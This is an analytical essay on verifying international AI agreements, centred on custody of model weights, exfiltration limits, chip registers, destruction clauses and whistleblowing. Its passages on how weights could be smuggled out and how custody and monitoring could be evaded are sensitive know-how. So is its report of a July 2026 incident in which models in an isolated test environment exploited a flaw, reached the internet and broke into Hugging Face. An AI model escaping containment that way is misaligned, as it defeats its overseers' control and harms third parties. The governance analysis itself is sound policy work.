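Guards will sometimes miss a smuggled memory card, so most proposals also call for encrypting the weights with keys that only approved chips hold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this model locking. The chips would encrypt the weights during training, including any part that moves off a chip. Researchers could train and test the model as usual, but nobody could run it on other hardware, even from a stolen copy, unless an oversight body granted a key.

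The verifier can then track the keys instead of the files. This is easier if the keys never leave the chips, because inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers. But an unprotected key is much easier to steal than a model. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and even a connection limited to 1 GB a day could send it out in about three milliseconds. The scheme therefore depends on chips that create their own keys and never reveal them, and the TEE.fail attack has shown how physical access can defeat that kind of protection. A thief would need to break only one chip if all 50,000 at the site shared a key, but ten if each of the ten chips holding the model had a separate key for its own tenth.

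A thief could also take an encrypted copy of the weights on day 80 and read it five years later if the key leaked. Changing the key before then would protect only the copies that the developer encrypted after the change. A verifier who knows that encrypted copies are outside the building therefore has to keep guarding the keys for as long as the model matters.

Harack and colleagues suggest that the developer and the verifier each lock the weights with their own key. The locked file would go to a neutral data centre for testing, and the verifier would release its key only if the model passed. The developer could then unlock its own copy without the verifier seeing the weights. This keeps an untested model out of use, but custody ends once the developer has an unlocked file it can copy. To continue custody, the verifier would have to release its key only to approved chips.

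Governments may not accept that. Harack and colleagues expect that if the agreement collapsed before the verifier released her key, the prover would never get the model and would have to train it again. A key that the verifier could withdraw later would be worse, since a rival could switch off a model that a country's armed forces or hospitals relied on. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules. They suggest, for example, requiring several parties to approve each use.

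It might be possible to tie a model permanently to one device. In a design that Harack and colleagues call speculative, the chip derives its key from tiny physical irregularities in a cover around it. Drilling through the cover would change the irregularities and destroy the key. After loading the model, technicians would blow fuses inside the chip so that it could never accept another, which means the owner could never update the model. Nobody knows whether the cover would keep its shape under ordinary heat and vibration.

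The company Taalas builds a model's weights into the transistors of a chip, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Each chip runs one model, at about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as an ordinary AI chip. Inspectors could count copies of such a model by counting chips, but the manufacturer needs the weights to design the chip, so it must also have at least one ordinary digital copy.

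Sources disagree about how much of this works now. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that existing hardware can already protect smaller models, and describes a system called TALOS that stops anyone from cloning a running program. It also notes that most confidential computing still runs on general-purpose processors, so protecting the largest models requires extending it to AI chips. Baker and colleagues say only that the approach "might" work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says hardware custody could support international commitments about who may use a model, but calls it "not a complete solution on its own".

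### How fast could the weights get out?

A model in use has to send readable replies to people outside, so the developer can't encrypt everything for the approved chips alone. It can limit how much goes out. If at most $u$ gigabytes of unchecked data leave each day, a file of $S$ gigabytes takes at least

$t = S/u$

days to leave. For the example model and a limit of 1 GB a day, that is 1,000 days. The limit works out at about 93 kilobits a second, less than twice the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. Text is compact, though, and at four bytes per token the model could still write 250 million tokens a day.

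A thief could cut the wait to 500 days by compressing the weights to 500 GB. If sites A and B each have their own allowance, he could send half from each and finish in 250 days. A thief inside the building could also distil the model first. The student from the earlier example has 100 billion weights, which would take 100 days to send at one byte each, or 50 if compressed to four bits. The parties would therefore have to base the limit on the smallest model worth stealing. The same limit makes distillation from outside very slow, because a trillion tokens of answers are about 4 TB and would take 4,000 days to send.

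One gigabyte a day is too little for a popular commercial service. Checking replies can allow more traffic. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that at a site that sends out 1,000 GB a day, their method would raise the minimum time needed to leak a 1 TB model undetected from about one day to more than 200 days.

These limits only delay a leak of the weights. At 1 GB a day, up to 365 GB could be outside after a year, and the verifier can't reset the count to zero. That delay may be enough if the model will be out of date in three years, but a clause with no end date needs more. The limit also applies only to the network. Under the *SL5 Standard*, larger transfers leave on encrypted drives, and each of those needs its own guard and its own entry in the records.

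Developers have their own reasons to slow the flow of data out of the systems that hold a model's weights. When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit this flow. It also required a second person to approve access to the weights. Neither measure lets an outsider check where the weights are.

### Who has which model

Inside the building, the verifier needs to know which models exist and which machines hold them. To track which models exist, Harack and colleagues propose a register that would list each model's hash, its developer, its test results, and the computation that went into it and into any earlier models used to make it. A distilled model's entry would therefore include the computation used to train its teacher. Every fine-tuned version would need a new entry.

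For the second purpose they propose a "tenancy ledger", in which each chip would permanently record the hash of every model loaded into its memory and the time it was loaded. Suppose the register allows four running copies of the example model at site A. Four copies need 40 chips, so if the ledgers show the weights on 50 chips at once, somebody is running a fifth copy.

A ledger of this kind doesn't record an engineer copying the file from one drive to another. This matters less if the stored file is encrypted, because only a chip with the key can decrypt it, and that chip keeps a ledger. The records are also only as reliable as the chips that sign them. Harack and colleagues suggest a further check that depends less on the chips' secret keys. The verifier would send a puzzle that a chip can solve in about 50 milliseconds only if it already has the declared model in memory. Loading a model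 takes at least several seconds, so a chip running something else would answer too late. The verifier would challenge all the declared chips at once so that one couldn't answer for another, much as simultaneous proofs of reserves stop two exchanges from showing the same coins.

Nobody has designed such a puzzle yet. It would also cover only the declared chips, so it would not detect a copy running on ten undeclared ones. Preventing such a copy would still depend on the security around the weights.

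### How well can anyone guard weights?

In a 2024 RAND report, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for AI developers, based on which attackers their defences would probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
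| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* counts 167 recommended protections. An agreement between the United States and China would presumably need SL5, because each country would want to steal the other's models.

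Developers are a long way from keeping weights under custody from the start of training. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a government with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that point would take years of intense work. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become rarer. If a developer declared that its weights were only at sites A and B, a copy on one such laptop would make the declaration false.

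RAND's levels also assume that the owner wants to protect the weights, but under an agreement the owner may want to remove a copy secretly. A government that planned to cheat could instruct the guards, choose the technicians and have a hidden cable laid during construction. A developer could therefore reach SL5 against everyone else and still give the verifier no assurance about its own conduct. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* requires that another party be able to verify the security against insiders. It recommends starting early because defences against the most capable governments could take many years to build.

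Letting rivals into the site also creates risks. Harack and colleagues note that each new flow of information to the verifier could be used to attack the site, and an inspector can carry a memory card just as an engineer can. They suggest that rival governments either develop the equipment together or publish its design and pay anyone who finds a flaw.

Ordinary maintenance is another weak point. Storing 10,000 one-terabyte checkpoints takes 5,000 two-terabyte drives. If 2% of the drives fail in a year, 100 need replacing, and each may contain a readable checkpoint. Custody would require technicians to shred the broken drives inside the building. They would also have to turn off automatic backups to other sites, or those sites would need guards too.

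An incident in July 2026 showed that isolation can fail even when the owner wants it to work. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in what it called a "highly isolated environment". According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the environment allowed one narrow connection for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service behind it, reached the open internet and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody reported that any weights leaked, but a custody scheme has to allow for models that try to escape as well as people who try to take the weights out.

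### Copies from before custody

Most models that exist today can't be brought under custody in this sense, because nobody outside their developers monitored the ways the weights could leave while the models were being made. Some models' weights have certainly leaked. In February 2023 Meta began sharing LLaMA, a family of language models, with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the online forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't remove those on people's own computers. The largest model had 65 billion weights, which took up only 130 GB at two bytes per weight.

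In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it behaved like one from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. In both cases the people who leaked the weights had received them legitimately, so guarding the developer's own data centre wouldn't have stopped them. Both leaks became known because somebody published the files, which a thief keeping a copy for private use would not have done.

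The question doesn't arise for models whose developers publish the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot says that it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some leading closed models in certain areas. Anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. An agreement could still restrict how people use such a model, but a clause stating that its weights are only at sites A and B would be false from the start.

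Custody of weights doesn't cover the knowledge of how to make them either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that, unlike a file of weights, this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on. An engineer who leaves site A without a copy of the weights may still be able to help someone else train a similar model for less money. That training would need many chips, so the verifier would have to look for it with the checks on training.

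### After a break

Suppose a power failure at site A turns off the cameras and network monitors for an hour on day 200, long enough to copy the example model four times. When the power returns, the inspectors search the building, hash every file and count every drive. They find everything in place, but this doesn't rule out a copy, because copying the weights would leave the originals unchanged.

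When a seal breaks in a plutonium store, nuclear inspectors can regain continuity of knowledge by measuring the material again. The inspectors at site A can't do the same for model weights, because neither a count of the files inside the site nor a proof of deletion can establish how many copies are outside.

The only remedy is other records that kept running during the gap. If the network monitors had their own batteries and the door seals were intact, the inspectors could rule out both routes even though the cameras were off. Harack and colleagues recommend overlapping records of this kind, each with its own hardware, because a cheat would have to defeat all of them at the same time. Encrypting the weights also makes an hour without cameras much less serious, because a thief could take only an encrypted file. If every record stopped, the verifier has to judge how likely it is that somebody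 took advantage of the gap.

Doubt also grows when nothing visible goes wrong, because every day is another opportunity to make a copy that might never come to light. If each day brings a one-in-10,000 chance that a copy leaves unnoticed, the chance that at least one has left after the 90 days of training and a year of use is about 4%, by the same formula as for finding false segments in a transcript. With a daily chance of one in 1,000, it is about 37%. In the search for hidden chemical weapons, by contrast, each quiet year made a hidden stock a little less likely.

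After a complete break in custody, the parties can start again only with a different model, which the developer trains from new random numbers. A thief who copied the old weights wouldn't have the new ones, so custody of the new model can be sound from its first checkpoint. Fine-tuning the old model wouldn't be enough, because anyone with a stolen copy could fine-tune it too. For the example model, a fresh start would take another 90 days and cost about $216 million in chip time, and the parties still couldn't be sure where the old weights are.

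## Choosing the check that fits each clause of an agreement

Governments can avoid some of this trouble by drafting clauses that a verifier can check. The table covers six common kinds of clause. The last column lists what would remain uncertain even if the check worked well.

| Clause | Kind of claim | Suitable check | When the check must begin | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Process | Sampled re-runs, compute accounting and a search for hidden chips | Before the first large run | Chips the verifier doesn't know about; better algorithms |
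| Required tests | Process and property | Testers run the test on a file with the declared hash | Before release | Sandbagging; later fine-tuning |
| No transfer of weights | Process | Custody, with a record of everything that leaves | At the first checkpoint | Exits the verifier doesn't know about |
| Storage only at named sites | State | Custody, plus hash checks at the sites | At the first checkpoint | Any gap in the records leaves lasting doubt |
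| Destruction of a model | Process for declared copies, state for the rest | Inspectors watch the destruction; custody beforehand | At the first checkpoint | Hidden or forgotten copies |
| Limits on use | Process | Chip register and logs of what each chip runs | When the limit takes effect | Use on a few chips |

A ban on transferring weights is a rule about events, like a cap on training. But it is as hard to check as a rule about location, because a transfer is quick and leaves little evidence. Negotiators therefore need to consider how long a breach would take and what evidence it would leave, as well as whether the clause is about events or location.

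They also need to consider what a late start would rule out. Inspectors who arrive a year late can still check every later training run but can't begin custody of a model that already exists.

### A cap on training, worked through

An agreement might include the clause "No party shall carry out a training run above $10^{26}$ operations." Before the clause takes effect, the verifier needs a register of the parties' chips. After that, she re-runs samples of each large declared run and uses compute accounting to look for spare capacity. If these checks worked so well that nobody would risk an illegal run on a registered chip, a cheat would use hidden chips instead.

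At 40% of top speed, 20,000 chips like those in the example would reach $10^{26}$ operations in about 145 days, while 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100. It would therefore be hard to cheat both quickly and secretly. If a site with 1,000 chips had a 20% chance of discovery each year, the chance of discovery over eight years would be $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%.

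The verifier can tolerate missing a thousand chips at first, but better algorithms gradually change this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took $10^{26}$ operations would take about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$, and the 1,000 hidden chips could train it in about 107 days. The chips wouldn't need to be hidden, because a run of that size would be far below the cap. The rule might then no longer prevent anything, even if the verifier could be quite sure that nobody had broken it.

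Scher and colleagues' draft agreement deals with this by restricting AI research as well. It also lets the head of the agreement's technical body lower the training limits immediately, for up to 30 days, without the governing council's approval. Restrictions on research are harder to check than training limits, because developing a good idea may take only a few people and a few chips.

Timing also matters because the parties can demand that an illegal run be stopped if the verifier discovers it halfway through. If she discovers it a month after it ended, the cheat has a finished model, and the parties have to deal with weights they can't keep track of.

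### A promise to destroy a model, worked through

Suppose the example model has been in use for a year, and nobody outside the developer has guarded its weights. Two governments then agree on the clause "The party shall destroy all copies of the model by 1 July."

The inspector starts with the declared copies. She checks the hashes of the files at sites A and B and asks for a list of backups, late checkpoints, compressed or fine-tuned versions, and copies held by customers. Then she watches technicians shred the drives. Afterward, she can be almost certain that the copies on the list no longer exist.

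To judge whether any others exist, she has to estimate how likely it was that somebody kept one. Suppose that 40 employees could read the weights during the year and that each had a one-in-1,000 chance of keeping a copy. That gives about 4%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 30% chance that the government ordered someone to set a copy aside. The chance of at least one hidden copy is then

$1 - 0.96 \times 0.70 \approx 33\%$.

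After the shredding, it is still 33%, because a dishonest government would let her watch just as willingly as an honest one.

Shredding the copies at A and B is still worth doing. Nobody can steal them afterwards, and the developer can't sell access to the model openly. Since no copies are permitted after that, finding one anywhere proves a breach, as finding a single banned missile did under the INF Treaty.

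If every copy is destroyed, however, the inspector has nothing to compare with a stray copy, which may have been compressed or fine-tuned. She could keep a million of the trillion weights, chosen at random, and record their positions. That sample is too small to run the model but large enough to identify a lightly altered copy. Reordering the model's internal units would defeat this test, so the parties might prefer to leave one complete copy in the trusted cluster. The clause could then no longer require the destruction of "all copies".

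A more modest clause would be easier to verify. The party could promise to destroy the listed copies in front of inspectors and never to run the model on registered chips. Inspectors can check both promises without having to establish that no other copies exist.

### What current proposals ask for

Most recent proposals restrict what developers do and leave out where finished models are kept.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote their draft to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article IV bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and further training above $10^{23}$ operations on models that existed before the agreement. Runs above $10^{22}$ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. These are all process clauses, and their limits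 are far below the one in the sample clause used here.

The state claims in Article V are about chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. It would also have to update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Neither Article IV nor Article V limits where weights may be. Article IV even adds copies, because the technical body can ask for checkpoints and the finished model.

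By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025, and many have published weights. They think it's feasible to stop large modifications to these models but not to stop people from using them, so they concentrate on training. They want to halt development before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, because after that an agreement would need more invasive controls on use.

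Their limit on modifications is weaker than their limit on new models. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. At that speed, the cluster would reach the $10^{23}$ limit on modifications in about 73 days. Retraining all the weights of a model as large as the example would take more memory than 16 H100s have, but retraining smaller published models would not.

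The White House accord of September 2026 is also about process. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the auditor's reports. The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do, including in hacking and biology, so the accord also touches on property claims. It is voluntary and sets no technical standards for the auditors.

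The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes the companies' task as showing that their processes for reducing risk are sound. It notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its public promise. An auditor could confirm that a company restricts access to its weights and reviews the access logs. That would be evidence of good practice and might make theft less likely, but it wouldn't show how many copies of the weights exist.

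In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. An embedded evaluator can watch training and testing as they happen and may hear about problems that never reach a written report. But she can vouch only for what happens after she arrives and in the places she can see. Evaluators who started at Anthropic tomorrow could therefore say a lot about its next model but little about who already has copies of the current ones.

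An open letter from employees of AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked governments to control the speed of AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that this would do more good than harm, but to prepare, they propose that governments set thresholds for when AI that automates AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

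The thresholds involve property claims, while a claim to have moved resources is a process claim. The process claim may be harder to check, because chips can do much the same calculations in a risky experiment as in a safety experiment. Fist and colleagues also recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements.

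The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally. As with any declaration, the department would have to worry about incidents that nobody reported.

Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

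Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, led to a testing clause. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) explains that the order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Both sides can easily settle whether a developer gave access, which is a process claim. But the White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so outsiders can't tell which properties the government tests for or what counts as passing. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret, as export rules for encryption have done for decades.

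### Export controls on weights

The clearest attempt to control who holds weights has been American export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

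The rule applied to models based on how much computation had gone into training them, which a government can check from records. To tell whether a company was obeying the rule, the department also needed to know where copies of the weights went, and for that it would have relied largely on the company. This is less of a problem in domestic law than it would be in a treaty. A company usually wants to keep its weights to itself and can face heavy penalties if a leak or a secret sale is discovered, whereas a government that has promised a rival not to share a model with its allies may want to break the promise.

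Another export order, in June 2026, showed that controlling access to a model is much easier than controlling copies of it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy.

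Anyone with an account could confirm that the service was off, because customers reached the models through Anthropic's own computers and had no weights to keep using. The shutdown did not show whether copies existed outside the service, and a spy with a stolen copy could have run it throughout the nineteen days.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a clause about their location no longer protects anything. Khawam writes that developers lose control when they publish, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

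Publishing a model's weights makes the model much easier to test, however. Two rival governments can each download the file, confirm from the hash that they have the same version, and run their own tests at home, whereas testing a secret model requires a trusted cluster and an agreement about who may see what. If their results differ, they can exchange test questions and try again. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in a June 2026 commentary in The Wire China that published models are therefore a promising place for the United States and China to start working together.

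A leading Chinese think tank with government ties has already tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested DeepSeek's models. The Wire China suggests a joint technical working group that could lead to shared standards. It also describes how hard it is to control where open models go. China bans Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing them, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

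Users can modify an open model, so testing only the published file doesn't show everything they can do with it. The Wire China notes that researchers have modified open models on small budgets for harmful purposes in biology and hacking. Before publication, testers should therefore try to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model themselves, then judge the result.

A clause such as "No party shall publish a model that fails test Y" would suit this situation. Breaches would be easy to notice because published models are public. The remaining difficulty is that a model could pass the test at release and fail it two years later, after someone has found a better way to fine-tune it.

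### Could a verifier ignore the weights and watch the chips?

A supporter of chip controls could still argue that the location of weights doesn't matter much. Weights on a drive do nothing until somebody runs them on chips, and chips are far easier to track. If a verifier knew where the chips were and what they were running, a stolen copy would be useless to whoever held it, and the verifier wouldn't need to search for drives.

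For mass use, this is largely right. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory and calculates about as fast as an H100. Suppose a server with eight of them runs the example model at a tenth of its top speed. Each token takes about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so the server produces

$\dfrac{8 \times 10^{15} \times 0.1}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 400$ tokens a second,

or about 35 million a day. A service with ten million users who each received 1,000 tokens a day would need about 290 such servers, with more than 2,300 chips. An illegal service of that size would need a building, a lot of power and a way to reach its customers, any of which could expose it.

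The argument fails for small-scale use. The server's eight chips have $8 \times 141 = 1{,}128$ GB of memory, enough to hold the terabyte of weights and leave 128 GB of working space. Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitoring for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of memory. The server, with the computing power of eight H100s, is below both limits, so its owner could run the example model without declaring anything. Its 35 million tokens a day could be plenty for a team looking for flaws in a power grid's software or planning a biological weapon.

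The parties could lower the limits. Scher and colleagues consider eight H100s as an alternative, and if the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, the lower limit would cover the server. But if the owner compressed the weights to 500 GB, they would fit on four H200s, which have 564 GB of memory and would fall below that limit. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly hard to enforce. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford a server with half as many.

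The example model could even run without AI chips, on an ordinary server with more than a terabyte of memory. The server has to read all the weights to produce each token, so if it reads 500 GB a second, each token takes two seconds. That is far too slow for a commercial service, but it still produces about 43,000 tokens a day, enough for a short novel every two days.

Controlling chips can therefore replace a location clause for models that are dangerous only when many people use them or many copies run at once. If a model is dangerous on one server, the location of its weights still matters. Tests can help the parties decide which kind of model they have. Because custody is expensive, they will want to reserve it for models that are dangerous even when only a few people have them.

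### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Copying a model's weights leaves no mark on the files, but the person who copied them knows about it. If the weights were not guarded from the start, human sources may be the only practical way to learn of a hidden copy.

They can also make the search much smaller. If an engineer reports a drive in a certain safe at site C, the inspector has only one place to look.

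However, fewer people need to know about a hidden copy of a model's weights than about a training run. Suppose each person who knows of a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. If 200 people know about an illegal training run, the chance that at least one comes forward within a year is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. If three people know about a hidden copy, the chance is about 3%.

The inspector who watched the shredding thought there was a 33% chance of a hidden copy. Ten years of silence would lower that to about 27% if three people would know about the copy, and to about 0.3% if 50 people would. A government that plans to use a hidden model across its army would have to tell far more than three people, so silence is better evidence against such a plan than against someone merely keeping a copy.

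These estimates assume that people report independently and can do so safely. An employee who keeps a copy against company policy may fear a colleague's report, but an officer who keeps one on government orders can have a colleague arrested for reporting it. Baker and colleagues analyse the problem of protecting whistleblowers from state suppression. Scher and colleagues' draft provides protected channels and incentives for whistleblowers while countries are gathering their chips.

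Interviews are most useful when many people ought to know the answer. An inspector could ask each member of the storage team separately which drives they had replaced and where the old ones went, then compare their accounts with the purchase records. A contradiction would be a reason to investigate further. If they all say they know of no hidden copy, how reassuring that is depends on how likely they were to know of one. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

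An intelligence agency can look for the copy without the other side's permission, and might intercept a message about it or notice someone using it. But even if the agency convinces its own government, it may be unable to prove what it knows to the other parties without exposing its source. The same difficulty has discouraged governments from requesting challenge inspections for chemical weapons.

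### How much doubt is acceptable?

Nitze's standard of effective verification requires inspectors to catch significant violations in time, but not to catch every violation. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, used much the same standard to defend the INF Treaty in 1988. Panda takes a similar view of AI and warns against planning for the worst case, because uncertainty about what a rival can do may push governments into harmful reactions. He adds that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology also limited inspectors.

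This standard is demanding but workable for a cap on training, because a significant breach takes months. For a location clause, the standard's requirements depend on how much harm one copy of the model could do. The parties might tolerate a 27% chance that somebody has a hidden copy if it can't do much harm, and watch for large-scale use. Hardly any government would accept that chance if one copy could help to kill a million people.

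Scher and colleagues think the stakes are even higher. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear powers, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. But they argue that a single superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". On that view, almost any failure is a significant breach. Yet their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored and lets countries keep their AI chips, which they describe as a balance between what would work and what governments might accept. Like Panda, they would tolerate some doubt, and they differ mainly on how bad a failure would be.

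More inspections would reduce the doubt, but they would also reveal more. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists cited in War on the Rocks, use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. A country needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but it may also learn where to attack in a later war. The trade-off is worst when permitted and forbidden activities share a building.

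Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays where it is and has one obvious purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting one may reveal a company's trade secrets. War on the Rocks places AI data centres between the two. They are big and easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies.

An inspector checking a training cap might learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. Even a plain report on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. War on the Rocks argues that improved analysis both helps to find breaches and extracts more secrets from the same data. It proposes that inspection systems separate the answer about compliance from all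 other information, and let the inspected country confirm what the systems collected, kept and passed on. It says that whether anyone can build such a system against a determined government is still "conjecture".

Clauses that require a list of sites expose the most, since a rival could use the list to choose targets. Another version of MIRI's draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this exposure as an advantage for chips. It observes that Iran agreed under its nuclear deal to run its centrifuges at two sites, both of which Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. It concludes that gathering chips together makes them easier to destroy if a country breaks the rules.

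The two versions also handle information differently. In the annotated one, an international agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes information on declared runs to the United States and China, so that each can check for itself. That would give the two governments more assurance, but each would also see more of what the other is doing.

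The two sides may not find the exchange worthwhile. War on the Rocks expects monitoring to appeal to both only if neither believes that a small lead would become permanent, since a country that expected to win the race would have little reason to warn its rival. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more pessimistic, arguing that the problems of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution, and that there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, which would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. Under a monopoly, a model found outside the authorised project would be evidence of a breach, but detecting such models would still be necessary.
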